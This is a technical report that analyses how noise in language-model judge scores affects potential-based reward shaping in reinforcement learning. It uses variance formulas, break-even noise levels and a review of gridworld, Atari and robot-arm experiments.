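A single σ also doesn't show how unevenly the noise is distributed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a model scored 312 outputs three times each. All three scores agreed for 69% of the outputs, but for about one output in 20 they varied by 10 points or more, and for one they varied by 25. The noise also depends on the type of task. In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B checked lists of facts and gave 86% to 90% of the items the same score in all five runs. On open-ended questions in *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3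 gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61% of the time.

### What remains at temperature zero

Lowering the temperature usually reduces the noise but may not remove it. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the standard deviation of five repeated scores fell from 1.01 points at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at zero. Sunkavalli found that one model became fully repeatable at temperature zero, but for the mid-priced and expensive models the variance fell by only 44% to 61%, which lowers the standard deviation by 25% to 38%.

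Yagubyan also asked the two models which of two answers was better. The share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to small numerical differences in how the provider runs the model. The order of the answers may also have contributed, because it varied between trials.

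When a model becomes repeatable, the effect is the same as caching. Temperature has little effect on a model's strictness. Sunkavalli found that average scores at temperatures 0 and 0.7 differed by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

A new model version can change the scores much more. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, about three times the query noise. If a provider made such a change during training, the potential would shift abruptly, and a replay buffer could contain rewards from both versions.

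### How large the total error is in newer models

*RoboReward* (2026) tests how well vision-language models rate a robot's progress in videos, on a scale from 1 to 5 (*TrustRoboReward*, 2026). It reports mean absolute errors of 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.89 for GPT-5.2, so newer or larger models were not always better. *D&A* (2026), which separates describing a video from assessing it, reports an error of 0.63 for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, or 0.16 when divided by the scale's width of 4.

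Query noise probably causes only a small part of that error. A mean absolute error of 0.16 implies a mean squared error of at least 0.025. If σ is between 0.043 and 0.067, as in the text studies, query noise accounts for at most 8% to 18% of it. One lasting error is a bias towards success. *D&A* shows that models given a plain request for a rating lean towards success even when the robot has failed.

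### How often models rank states correctly

Many programs ask a language model which of two states is better, then train a network on its answers and use that network as the potential. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on gridworlds in which an agent has to reach a goal. Lock has one locked door between the agent and the goal, and MultiLock has two. The table gives the share of 1,000 pairs of consecutive states that each model ranked correctly, followed by the share that a network trained on its rankings got right.

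| Task | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral | Llama-3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoLock | 0.69 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.93 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Lock | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| MultiLock | 0.58 / 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

GPT-4 nearly solved this test in 2024, while Llama-3 8B scored close to chance on Lock. The network is often more accurate than the rankings it is trained on, because it has to fit one consistent set of scores to many conflicting rankings. This fitting doesn't remove errors that the language model repeats across similar states.

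These accuracies cannot be converted into σ, because a model that ranks 65% of pairs correctly may get the same 35% wrong every time, or its ranking of every pair may vary between queries. Lin and colleagues therefore measure confidence by repeating a query and counting how often the model gives the same ranking.

A trained network has no query noise until the program retrains it, but its scores still depend partly on chance. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and their scores for the same answer were quite different. Querying only one of them repeatedly would miss this variation and suggest that σ is zero.

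Results from 2026 on a harder game, Connect Four, are weaker than GPT-4's. Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *LocusRL*, checked 9,954 stored scores that a GLM model had given to moves. The scores pointed in the right direction 80% of the time, but 556 of 3,444 avoidable mistakes received a positive score. Because the program stored the scores, the agent would get the same wrong score each time it repeated one of these mistakes. The store also held scores for only 34% of the moves looked up in one training set-up and 43% in another.

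### When the order decides the answer

Müller and Kudenko's audit of their image comparisons shows how large an order effect can be. For each of seven robot tasks, they took 100 images from successful runs and asked a model to compare every pair in both orders. They also had it compare each image with itself, for a total of 10,000 comparisons per task. Ovis2 judged the first four tasks in the table and Qwen3-VL judged the other three.

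| Task | Preferred first image | Preferred second image | No preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press | 1,906 | 8,094 | 0 | 0.594 |
| Window-open | 639 | 9,361 | 0 | 0.547 |
| Drawer-open | 567 | 9,335 | 98 | 0.477 |
| Door-open | 1,117 | 8,857 | 26 | 0.485 |
| Microwave | 5,436 | 3,951 | 613 | 0.753 |
| Top-burner | 5,356 | 4,081 | 563 | 0.702 |
| Light-switch | 3,703 | 5,590 | 707 | 0.604 |

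Ovis2 preferred the second image at least 80% of the time. This is bias rather than noise, because more queries in the same order would confirm it. A model that always chose the second image would be 49.5% accurate, because it would be right in exactly one of the two orders for each of the 4,950 pairs of different images and wrong whenever it compared an image with itself.

We also used the counts to estimate how often Ovis2 was right when it chose the same image in both orders. Only these pairs can move the accuracy away from 49.5%. Each includes one choice of the first image, so window-open has at most 639 of them. If all were correct, the accuracy would be at most (4,950 + 639)/10,000 = 55.9%. The actual accuracy was 54.7%, so at least 90% of these choices were right. Ovis2 could therefore often recognise progress on this task, but the order of the images usually determined its choice.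 On drawer-open and door-open, most of the choices that stayed the same in both orders were wrong.

The bias's effect on the potential depends on how the program orders the images in each pair. Müller and Kudenko randomise this order, so the bias favours every image equally often and mostly pushes the trained scores closer together. If a program always showed the earlier state first, the same bias would make almost every move look like progress.

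Pairwise judgments can also be unstable even at low temperature. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable a small Qwen3 model's preferences were within pairs of answers. On hard pairs, the instability score was 0.38 at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that random sampling was not the main cause. On easy pairs, the score was about 0.13.

### Why neighbouring states are the hard case

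Shaping depends on comparisons between neighbouring states, which are usually hard pairs. If progress rises evenly from 0 to 1 over H steps, neighbours differ by 1/H. A longer task makes this difference smaller, but σ stays the same. If the errors are normal and independent, the model scores the better of two neighbours higher with probability

N(1/(Hσ√2)),

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. For the two measured values of σ, this gives

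| Steps in the task | True difference | σ = 0.043 | σ = 0.067 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 95% | 85% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 63% | 58% |
| 200 | 0.005 | 53% | 52% |

These figures assume that the model's scores are right on average, so any error it repeats would be additional. They also ignore rounding. On a scale from 1 to 10, one point is 0.11 of the range, so neighbouring states in a 50-step task would often get the same score even if the model repeated its scores exactly.

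Experiments with text also show that distant comparisons are more reliable than close ones. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* used answers from three widely separated levels. The rank correlation between average scores and true levels stayed at about 0.88 at every temperature, although the noise rose 14-fold. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* compared eight successive versions of the same table. Agreement between three repeated rankings averaged 0.36, on a measure where identical rankings score 1 and three random rankings average about 0.33. Tied scores can lower this measure.

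Changes between neighbouring video frames are also often too small to register. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) used a trained progress model to score videos of robots. Depending on the robot's control model, the change in progress fell below a noise threshold in 22% to 48% of steps, though some of these robots had actually stalled.

### Whether neighbours share their errors

If the model overrates two neighbouring states by the same amount, the errors almost cancel in the shaping reward, just as an error common to all of a critic's values almost cancels in a TD error. This probably happens quite often, because neighbouring states tend to look alike. But *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) points out that states that look alike can belong to different stages of a task. If the model gives them the same score, it misses the progress between them.

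Separate calls to a model sample their words independently, so even two scores for the same state have unrelated query noise. The noise therefore does not cancel just because two states are similar. Neighbouring states share noise only if their calls have a random element in common, such as a prompt drawn once per episode, or if the model scores both states in one call.

Some evidence suggests that scores from one call share errors. When cheaper models graded five aspects of an essay in a single call, Sunkavalli found a median correlation of 0.31 between the scores after removing the effects of essay quality and strictness. Separate calls reduced it to 0.16. These correlations reflect judgements that a model would repeat across queries as well as query noise, and they concern aspects of one essay rather than neighbouring states.

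If the noise in two neighbouring scores has correlation ρ, the noise in one shaping reward has variance

(1 + γ² − 2γρ)σ².

At γ = 0.99, a correlation of 0.31 lowers this variance from 1.98σ² to 1.37σ² and the standard deviation by 17%. In a 50-step task, the correlation would have to reach somewhere between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on which measured σ applies, for the noise to be as small as the true difference.

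Scoring neighbours in pairs also gives each intermediate state two scores from separate queries, one for the move into it and one for the move out. With full returns, a long episode and a correlation of 0.31 within each pair, the noise multiplier is about 69. It would be 99.5 if all the scores were independent, and 1 if each state were scored once and that score reused when the agent leaves. Pairwise scoring would need a correlation of 0.99 to match the reused score.

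## At what noise level is shaping slower than no shaping?

The answer depends on how often the agent reaches the goal without shaping. If it sometimes does, its rewards vary so much that it needs many episodes to learn from them. A good potential lowers that variance, and query noise raises it. A short formula gives the noise level at which the two effects cancel, and above that level shaping is slower. If the agent almost never reaches the goal, it has almost no rewards to learn from, and shaping is slower only if following the noisy scores takes longer than finding the goal by chance.

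### Why more variance means more samples

Doubling the variance of a single gradient estimate doubles the samples needed, as noted earlier. Much the same rule holds for training as a whole, which strings together thousands of estimates, each for a slightly different policy. Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, bound the number of episodes that a policy-gradient method needs before the expected length of the gradient falls to η. Without constants, the bound is

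ΔL/η² + ΔLV/η⁴,

where Δ is the gap between the best achievable return and that of the starting policy, L limits how fast the gradient changes as the parameters change, and V is the largest variance of a gradient estimate from one episode. The second term dominates when √V is larger than η, which is the usual situation.

Shaping with a terminal potential of zero lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it doesn't change Δ or L. With full returns, shaping changes only V in the bound, so the dominant term changes in proportion to the variance.

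An upper bound alone doesn't prove that noise slows learning, because a better method might need fewer episodes. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) largely rules this out for smooth functions in general. In the worst case, a method that sees only unbiased gradient estimates with variance V needs at least a constant times ΔLV/η⁴ of them. Paczolay and colleagues extend the result to a simplified model of policy learning that hides the states and actions from the learner. They note that the bound does not strictly apply to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent sees both.

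Some methods can use fewer episodes by making an extra assumption. They use each episode to estimate the gradient for both the current policy and the previous one, and the difference between the two estimates is less noisy than either. Paczolay and colleagues propose a version whose dominant term is proportional to √V/η³, so doubling the variance requires about 41% more episodes instead of 100% more. If the other constants stay the same, the break-even point is still where the variance with shaping equals the variance without it. The guarantee also requires a bound on the length of ∇ log π, which Gaussian policies generally don't satisfy.

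The gradient noise scale leads to the same rule by a different route. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, introduced the version that Wei and colleagues later adapted. They approximate the objective by a quadratic function around the current parameters and ask how much one update can improve it. With a batch of B samples and a noise scale of ν, the best step size and the resulting improvement are both smaller than their noiseless values by the factor

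1/(1 + ν/B).

If B is much smaller than ν, the improvement is about B/ν of the maximum, so twice the variance halves the progress per sample. For a whole training run, McCandlish and colleagues derive a trade-off between the number of updates and the number of samples. At a fixed batch size, it rearranges to

samples needed = S(B + ν),

where S is the number of updates that a noiseless gradient would need. Across tasks that included Atari games and the video game Dota 2, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, caution that this use of the noise scale rests on strong assumptions. The formula is therefore better suited to comparing two set-ups than to predicting how long either will take.

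### The break-even formula

Let v₀ be the variance of the unshaped return or advantage estimate. A noiseless potential reduces it to v₀/g, where g is the noise-free gain, and query noise adds cσ². Shaping needs more samples than no shaping when

v₀/g + cσ² > v₀,

which means

σ² > v₀(1 − 1/g)/c.

The break-even noise σ* is the square root of the right-hand side. This formula is new to this report. It assumes that both estimates have the same average and that the size of the policy's gradient terms ψₜ is unrelated to the variance, so that the variance of the advantages carries over to the gradient.

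For example, if v₀ = 0.09, the variance of a 0/1 reward when the agent succeeds 10% of the time, a potential with g = 3 removes two thirds of the variance. Noise can then add up to 0.06 to the variance before shaping becomes slower than no shaping. The table uses γ = 0.99 and long episodes. Its last two columns give the number of episodes needed with shaping divided by the number needed without it, at the two noise levels measured on text.

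| Estimate | c | σ* | Episodes at σ = 0.043 | Episodes at σ = 0.067 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE, λ = 0.95, shared queries | 1.02 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| GAE, λ = 0.95, separate queries | 17.1 | 0.059 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| Full return, separate queries | 99.5 | 0.025 | 2.4 | 5.3 |

With shared queries and the measured noise, the agent needs about 35% to 38% of the episodes it would need without shaping, compared with 33% for a noiseless potential. With separate queries and full returns, the same potential and language model make learning two to five times slower. With separate queries and GAE, whether shaping slows learning depends on which of the two measurements applies. Cached scores have no break-even noise once the critic has learned their fixed errors, because c is then zero.

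Without discounting, the noise from separate queries depends on the length of the task. Averaged over an episode, the multiplier for full returns is then H. For the same v₀ and g, this gives

σ* = √(0.06/H),

or 0.0775 for 10 steps, 0.0245 for 100 and 0.0077 for 1,000. A model with σ = 0.067 breaks even at 13 steps, and one with σ = 0.043 at 32. With shared queries, σ* stays at 0.245 for any length.

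Improving the potential beyond g = 3 raises the limit σ* by at most 22%, which would require removing all of the task's own variance. A weaker potential lowers σ* much more, by almost two thirds at g = 1.1 and to zero at g = 1.

### Why v₀ and g do not stay fixed

The example holds v₀ and g constant to isolate the effect of c, but in practice γ and λ change all three. The table therefore doesn't show that GAE tolerates more noise than full returns. In the earlier 50-step task with an exact critic, lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 cut both the task's own variance and the noise from separate queries to about a third. Because v₀ and c fall together, σ* hardly changes for a given g. With shared queries, c stays near 1 while v₀ still falls to about a third, so the same change in λ reduces σ* by about 40%.

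Discounting also lowers v₀ in a task with a single reward at the end. At γ = 0.99, a success 100 steps away contributes 0.37 to the return, so the variance falls from 0.09 to about 0.012. Discounting can lower g too. If the potential equals the true probability of success, it is 2.7 times the discounted value of a state 100 steps from the end. A baseline adds variance when it exceeds about twice the value, so with full returns g is below 1 and no level of query noise is low enough for shaping to help. A critic can correct the mismatch, but it takes time to train.

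In tasks where rewards accumulate, a higher γ can instead make query noise less important relative to the task's variance, V. This happens if V grows as fast as Paczolay and colleagues' bound on it, which grows as 1/(1 − γ)³, because the noise that separate queries add to the gradient grows only roughly as 1/(1 − γ)².

Both v₀ and g also change during training. Han and Yang found that the variance of policy gradients differs greatly between policies, so a single v₀ can't describe a whole run. The gain g approaches 1 as the critic learns, so shaping can reduce the number of samples needed early in training but increase it later.

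Suppose an unshaped run spends half its episodes in an early phase and half in a late one, with v₀ = 0.09 in both. If shaping has a gain of 3 in the early phase and 1 in the late one, it saves a third of all episodes before accounting for noise. The break-even noise variance is then half that of the original example, which lowers σ* to 0.17 for GAE with shared queries, 0.042 for GAE with separate queries and 0.017 for full returns with separate queries. Since 0.042 is just below the lower of the two measured noise levels, a program with separate queries would be slightly slower than no shaping over the whole run, even if it was faster at first.

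σ* also depends strongly on the success rate p. When successes are rare, v₀ = p(1 − p) is close to p, so σ* shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of p. At a success rate of 1% instead of 10%, the two GAE values in the table fall to 0.080 and 0.020. σ* approaches zero as p does, which seems to rule out shaping in the tasks where it is most needed.

For full returns, that conclusion is correct, because the potential adds noise without guiding a failing agent. But with a short horizon, the potential guides the agent. The shaped and unshaped estimates then have different averages, and comparing their variances misses the main benefit of shaping.

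### When the agent has to find the goal first

How long random exploration takes depends on whether mistakes are easy to undo. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) studies a Q-learner that acts at random for a fixed period and then always picks the action with the highest estimated value. Its learning time depends on the covering length, which is the number of steps it needs to have at least a 50% chance of trying every action in every state.

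They prove that the covering length stays manageable when no bottleneck divides the states too sharply and every action that leads from one state to another has a counterpart that leads back with the same probability. Most gridworlds have such matching actions, and the Atari game Pong roughly does. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents often fail because they never find a first reward, is closer to an environment where one wrong move undoes a long run of correct ones.

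Two chains of states illustrate the difference. Each has H moves between the start and the goal, and the average potential rises by 1/H with each correct move. The calculations are original to this report and assume that γ = 1, that every visit produces new scores with independent errors, and that the agent judges an action by its average immediate shaping reward.

**A chain with moves forward and back.** A move forward earns 1/H on average and a move back earns −1/H, so the gap to detect is 2/H. Each shaping reward contains two errors and has variance 2σ². After n tries of each action, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 2σ/√n. For the gap to be z standard errors wide, the agent needs

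n = z²σ²H²

tries of each action. With z = 2, the averages point the wrong way in about one state in 44.

An agent that ignores the scores and moves at random takes about H² steps to reach the goal for the first time. The middle columns of the next table give the total number of tries needed to learn the direction in all H states at z = 2, with n rounded up to a whole number.

| Moves to the goal | Tries at σ = 0.043 | Tries at σ = 0.067 | Random steps to the goal |
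|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 50 | 1,900 | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| 200 | 118,000 | 288,000 | 40,000 |

Without noise, one try of each action per state would be enough, or 400 tries on the longest chain. Noise can therefore cancel the whole gain. The total number of tries grows as 2z²σ²H³ and the random search only as H², so they are equal when

H = 1/(2z²σ²).

That is 68 moves for σ = 0.043 and 28 for σ = 0.067. On longer chains, an agent moving at random will probably reach the goal before it learns the route from the scores.

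Caching doesn't help until the agent has task rewards to learn from, although it solves the problem after that. Each state has one stored score, so further visits repeat the same errors. On the 50-move chain, the stored scores of a state's two neighbours are in the wrong order 26% of the time at σ = 0.043 and 34% of the time at σ = 0.067. Only rewards from the task can correct the errors in those states.

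In a chain where a wrong move leads back to the start, an agent has to make H correct moves in a row to reach the goal by chance, which takes about 2^H tries when there are two actions. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses such a chain to show that the expected number of episodes before the first success grows exponentially with the chain's length. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) restates a 1991 result by Whitehead that a Q-learner that mostly takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one also needs exponentially many observations. Liu and Brunskill add that a short route to the goal doesn't help if the agent has to find it at random.

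Learning from noisy scores takes far fewer tries. In the starting state, a correct move raises the potential by 1/H and a wrong one leaves the agent where it was. The gap between them is half as wide as on the reversible chain, so the agent needs 4z²σ²H² tries of each action. With 50 moves, z = 2 and σ = 0.067, that is 180 tries. Later states are easier to learn because a wrong move there loses all the potential gained so far.

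On a long chain of this kind, no realistic amount of query noise makes shaping slower than relying on chance, even by a pessimistic count. If the agent had to try both actions 180 times in each of the 50 states, and walk 50 steps for every try, the total would be 900,000 steps. Chance needs about 2⁵⁰ tries, or 10¹⁵. At σ = 0.067, the pessimistic count is lower than 2^H for any chain of H ≥ 12 moves. At σ = 0.5, the largest possible value, it is lower for chains of 21 or more moves.

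Bahrpeyma describes an older theory by Laud and DeJong that explains the gain in both chains. They measure how many decisions separate an action from the next informative reward, and attribute the benefit of shaping to reducing that number. A noiseless potential reduces it from as many as H to one. Query noise leaves the next reward just as close but makes it less informative, so the agent has to see it more times. This repetition takes a polynomial number of tries, which is a serious slowdown only if succeeding by chance also takes a polynomial number.

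Most tasks are probably less extreme than either chain. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) measures difficulty by how many steps ahead an agent has to look and how many random continuations it has to sample to compare its options. It proves that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with this measure rather than with the task's full length. The measure was much smaller than the full length in most of the paper's test environments, and it also predicted the effects of reward shaping. A long task in which random play often gives useful feedback may therefore be closer to the reversible chain.

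### What the chain comparison leaves out

The count for the reversible chain assumes that the agent learns about each state separately, as it would with a table. A neural network can combine evidence from many states, so if moving right is correct everywhere, the agent needs only z²σ²H² tries of each action in total. For 200 moves and σ = 0.067, that is about 1,400 tries for both actions together, instead of 288,000. This is fewer than the 40,000 random steps.

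The same ability can help an agent without shaping. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) notes that a network easily learns to predict the same action in every state and then suddenly solves the whole chain. The paper therefore randomizes the correct action for each state, removing the pattern and restoring the exponential difficulty.

The calculation also favours shaping by assuming that the agent keeps judging moves by their immediate shaping reward. An ordinary critic gradually learns the potential, which then cancels out, so the guidance fades while the agent is still averaging out the noise. At a learning rate of 0.1, starting values lose most of their weight within 22 updates, but the agent in the 50-move chain has to try each action 19 to 45 times. Deliberately shortening the horizon, as Cheng and colleagues do, keeps the guidance in place while λ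 stays low.

The random walk's H² steps also understate how long learning takes without shaping. They count only the steps needed to reach the goal once, and a method that updates one value at a time is slow to pass the reward back through the chain. The comparison leaves out the effects of starting values and constant shifts of the potential that Müller and Kudenko found.

Optimistic starting values also speed up exploration and don't require a language model, although Liu and Brunskill expect that the extremely high values one proof requires would cause far too much exploration in practice. On the chain with trapdoors, a workable exploration bonus would be much harder for shaping to beat than random moves. Neither calculation includes errors that the model repeats on every query, which can mislead the agent on either chain.

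### Larger batches and smaller steps

Larger batches and smaller steps both make the updates more accurate by averaging out noise, but they also require more samples. In the formula S(B + ν), the number of samples increases with batch size.

In the earlier example with σ = 0.1, separate queries made the variance 6.6 times as large. The table gives the total number of episodes and updates for this example, as multiples of S, when the noise scale without shaping is 100 episodes.

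| Batch size | Episodes, no shaping | Episodes, noisy shaping | Ratio | Updates, no shaping | Updates, noisy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 670 | 6.1 | 11 | 67 |
| 100 | 200 | 760 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,660 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

With 1,000 episodes per batch, noisy shaping uses only 1.5 times as many units as no shaping. The ratio is lower because both agents collect far more episodes than they need. The agent with noisy shaping uses 1,660 units, compared with 670 at the smaller batch size, and each extra episode requires more calls to the language model. The batch size doesn't change which agent needs fewer episodes, because B affects both totals equally.

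Large batches can still be worthwhile if simulation takes little compute and runs in parallel, because they need far fewer updates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* by training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, without shaping. With eight answers per problem, the model needed about 123,000 answers to reach the target accuracy at every batch size from 128 to 1,024 problems. Training time fell from 11.9 to 8.4 hours over this range because the hardware generated answers more efficiently. With 2,048 or 4,096 problems per batch, the model needed 1.6 times as many answers, and training took longer than with 128.

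The number of answers needed stayed constant, as expected when noise dominates the gradient. Larger batches reduced the number of updates but did not change the amount of data needed to average out the noise. This result depended on raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 128 to 256 problems without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more answers.

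Smaller steps similarly slow training. In the model of McCandlish and colleagues, the best step size is proportional to 1/(1 + ν/B). At a batch size B of 10, raising the noise scale ν from 100 to 660 makes the best step about six times smaller, and each update then achieves about a sixth as much. Keeping the old step size would be worse, because it is about six times the new best one, and any step more than twice the best size lowers expected performance. Reducing the learning rate until training is stable again therefore doesn't avoid the slowdown.

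Larger batches can even make query noise harder to tolerate when λ is below 1. Relying on a potential to predict distant rewards introduces a bias, and averaging doesn't remove it. Wei and colleagues describe such a bias by the alignment a, the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient. The expected cosine for a batch is then about a/√(1 + ν/B). Comparing this with an unbiased unshaped estimate, which has a = 1 and a noise scale of ν₀, shows that the shaped estimate points in a better direction only if its own noise scale is below

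a²ν₀ − (1 − a²)B.

With a = 0.9 and ν₀ = 1,000, the limit is about 810 for very small batches, 620 for batches of 1,000 episodes and 430 for batches of 2,000. For batches of more than about 4,300 episodes, even a shaped estimate with no variance would be worse than the unshaped one.

Wei and colleagues' experiments show how much this limit depends on the horizon. They compared GRPO with a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic's predictions, so the critic played the same role as a potential does in shaping. On Pendulum, GRPO did better at every batch size tested when episodes had 5 steps. With 25 steps, it did better only with at least 256 episodes per batch, and with 200 steps, only at 65,536. In long tasks, a biased estimate with lower variance can therefore remain the better choice up to very large batches, but query noise adds variance and so reduces this advantage.

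## What have experiments with noisy potentials found?

The experiments and the theory agree that noise delays an agent that would have found the goal anyway, and that even an unreliable potential can help an agent that would otherwise almost never find it. There is less evidence on how much noise is too much, because most studies change the quality of the potential along with its noise.

### A potential made only of noise

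Devlin and Kudenko tested a potential that contains no information. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. It lost 1 point per step and gained 100 at the goal, and the program reset the episode if it lasted 1,000 steps. Each time the agent entered a state, the program drew a random potential between 0 and 50. This is equivalent to shared queries to a model whose average score is 25 everywhere.

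The agent used Q-learning with a step size of 0.05. At first it took random actions 40% of the time, and this share fell to zero over the first 500 of 1,000 episodes. Over 100 repetitions, agents with and without shaping all learned the 41-step route, but the shaped agents took longer.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests why. Potentials drawn evenly between 0 and 50 have a standard deviation of 14.4, so the noise in a single shaping reward has a standard deviation of 20.4. If the value of the next state stays fixed, the noise in an action value settles at a standard deviation of

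20.4 × √(0.05/1.95) ≈ 3.3.

The agent loses at most 2 points for a wrong step in this maze, one for the step and one for going back. The noise is therefore larger than the difference the agent has to learn.

The agents probably settled on the best route anyway because Q-learning updates only the value of the action the agent takes. When noise pushes a poor action's value down, a greedy agent stops choosing that action and the value stays low. Noise can also push down the best action's value, but the agent then tries the alternatives, and their values fall in turn.

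The maze is a harsher test of shaping than most language models would be. Its noise divided by the goal reward of 100 is 0.14, which is two to three times the level found in the studies of text grading. The potential also offers no guidance to offset the noise.

A second potential in the same maze was misleading. The program drew it at random between 0 and the agent's distance from the goal, so on average it rewarded moving away. Agents trained with it also learned more slowly than agents without shaping, but Devlin and Kudenko consider the uninformative potential the worst case for this maze, because moving away from the goal is sometimes correct. The amount of noise may also have contributed, since five steps from the goal the misleading potential has a standard deviation of only 1.4, compared with 14.4 for the uninformative one.

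### Noise added to a useful potential

In an older experiment, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) took a potential that worked and made it noisier. For *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a small network on people's descriptions of clips from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The network estimates the probability that an agent's actions so far match an instruction such as "climb down the ladder". The potential is that probability minus the probability that they do not match, so it runs from −1 to 1.

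The experiments used PPO on 15 tasks that give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. After 500,000 steps, agents with shaping had completed an average of 1,529 episodes, compared with 903 for agents without it. Shaping sped up learning significantly on 11 tasks and slowed it on one, where the network had misinterpreted the instructions. That error is not query noise, because it would recur on every query.

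Goyal and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the potential, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1.0, and the shaped agents still did better than the unshaped ones. This result is surprisingly strong because the noise at the highest setting varied at least as much as the useful signal. The potential stays between −1 and 1, so its own standard deviation cannot exceed 1.

It does not give a break-even point, however. The program multiplied each shaping reward by a coefficient chosen on the other tasks, and the paper does not report the coefficient's value. A coefficient of 0.1 would reduce the largest noise to 0.1 relative to the goal reward, well below the break-even point of 0.24 in the earlier example with shared queries. The paper also does not specify whether a state had the same noisy score when the agent entered it as when the agent left it. It is also unclear how many tasks the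 results cover, because the text presents them as results for one task and the caption describes an average over all tasks.

### Rankings with a known share of errors

Other experiments control how often a model ranks two states correctly. Wrong rankings affect a potential differently from noise in its scores. Suppose a network learns to score just two states from many comparisons, and a fraction a of the labels is correct. If the errors are random, the usual training method fits a score difference of

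ln[a/(1 − a)].

Müller and Kudenko map such scores to a potential between 0 and 0.9. If the two scores are centred on zero, the potentials differ by 0.45 at 90% accuracy, by 0.09 at 60% and by nothing at 50%. With enough labels, random errors therefore shrink the differences in potential instead of making the potential noisy. The network also keeps each state's score fixed until the next round of training, as a cache would.

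Lin and colleagues prove that contradictory rankings of two states bring their scores closer together. They see this as an advantage, because the agent then receives almost no shaping reward where the language model's rankings are uncertain.

In experiments with one query per pair of states, how well agents learned depended heavily on the language model. Agents learned three gridworlds quickly with potentials based on GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B. With potentials based on the weaker models, Mixtral and Llama-3 8B, they failed to learn the two gridworlds with locked doors. Agents that used the scores directly as rewards also failed in those two gridworlds.

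One experiment used artificial rankings for the hardest gridworld to test whether repeated queries could help. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 90%, with one to ten answers per pair. At 60% accuracy, the average return was zero with one answer per pair and nearly optimal with ten. Each condition had three random seeds.

Averaging explains part of this improvement. If each answer is independently right 60% of the time, the majority of ten answers is right about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The network then combines evidence from many pairs, which can raise accuracy further. Averaging works best when errors differ from one answer to the next, as the artificial ones do, but a real model may repeat the same mistake ten times. Five queries to Mixtral led to faster learning than one in all four environments tested, so at least some of its errors varied.

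Querying a model more times cannot correct errors caused by a misleading prompt. In Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, the prompt asked the models to compare the robot's speed in two successive states. Lin and colleagues report that the weaker models then favoured moving faster over simply moving forward, and that agents did better when they used the scores directly as rewards.

These experiments also departed from standard potential-based shaping. The reward was Φ(s') − Φ(s) rather than γΦ(s') − Φ(s), even though the learner used a discount factor of γ = 0.99. This adds a bonus of 0.01Φ(s') to every move, which can make it worthwhile to linger in states where Φ is high. Most experiments subtracted a fixed penalty per step to counter this, and the shaped reward appears to have replaced the task reward entirely. A poor potential could therefore change the best policy as well as slow learning.

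Müller and Kudenko's more recent experiments keep the task reward and use the correct formula. In one, they trained soft actor-critic to open a door with a simulated robot arm. Every 4,000 steps, the potential's network received 20 new labels from a program that knew the true distances and reversed a chosen share of the labels at random. They did 20 runs at each accuracy level.

Agents learned faster with more accurate labels, and they began to do better than with the sparse reward at an accuracy of about 0.6. Below 0.5, the potential tends to be higher for the wrong state, and agents usually did worse than with the sparse reward early in training. They eventually learned to open the door even when every label was wrong.

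The paper is not entirely consistent about this experiment, because it also states that all the shaped runs outperformed the sparse baseline. Both claims could be true if the misled agents fell behind at first and overtook the baseline later, but that wouldn't explain why the gains begin at 0.6. The baseline is also not quite comparable to the shaped agents. In the default settings, its replay buffer held 1,000,000 moves and theirs held 200,000, so part of any difference may come from the buffers. Comparisons between shaped agents don't have this problem, and they show that accuracy matters.

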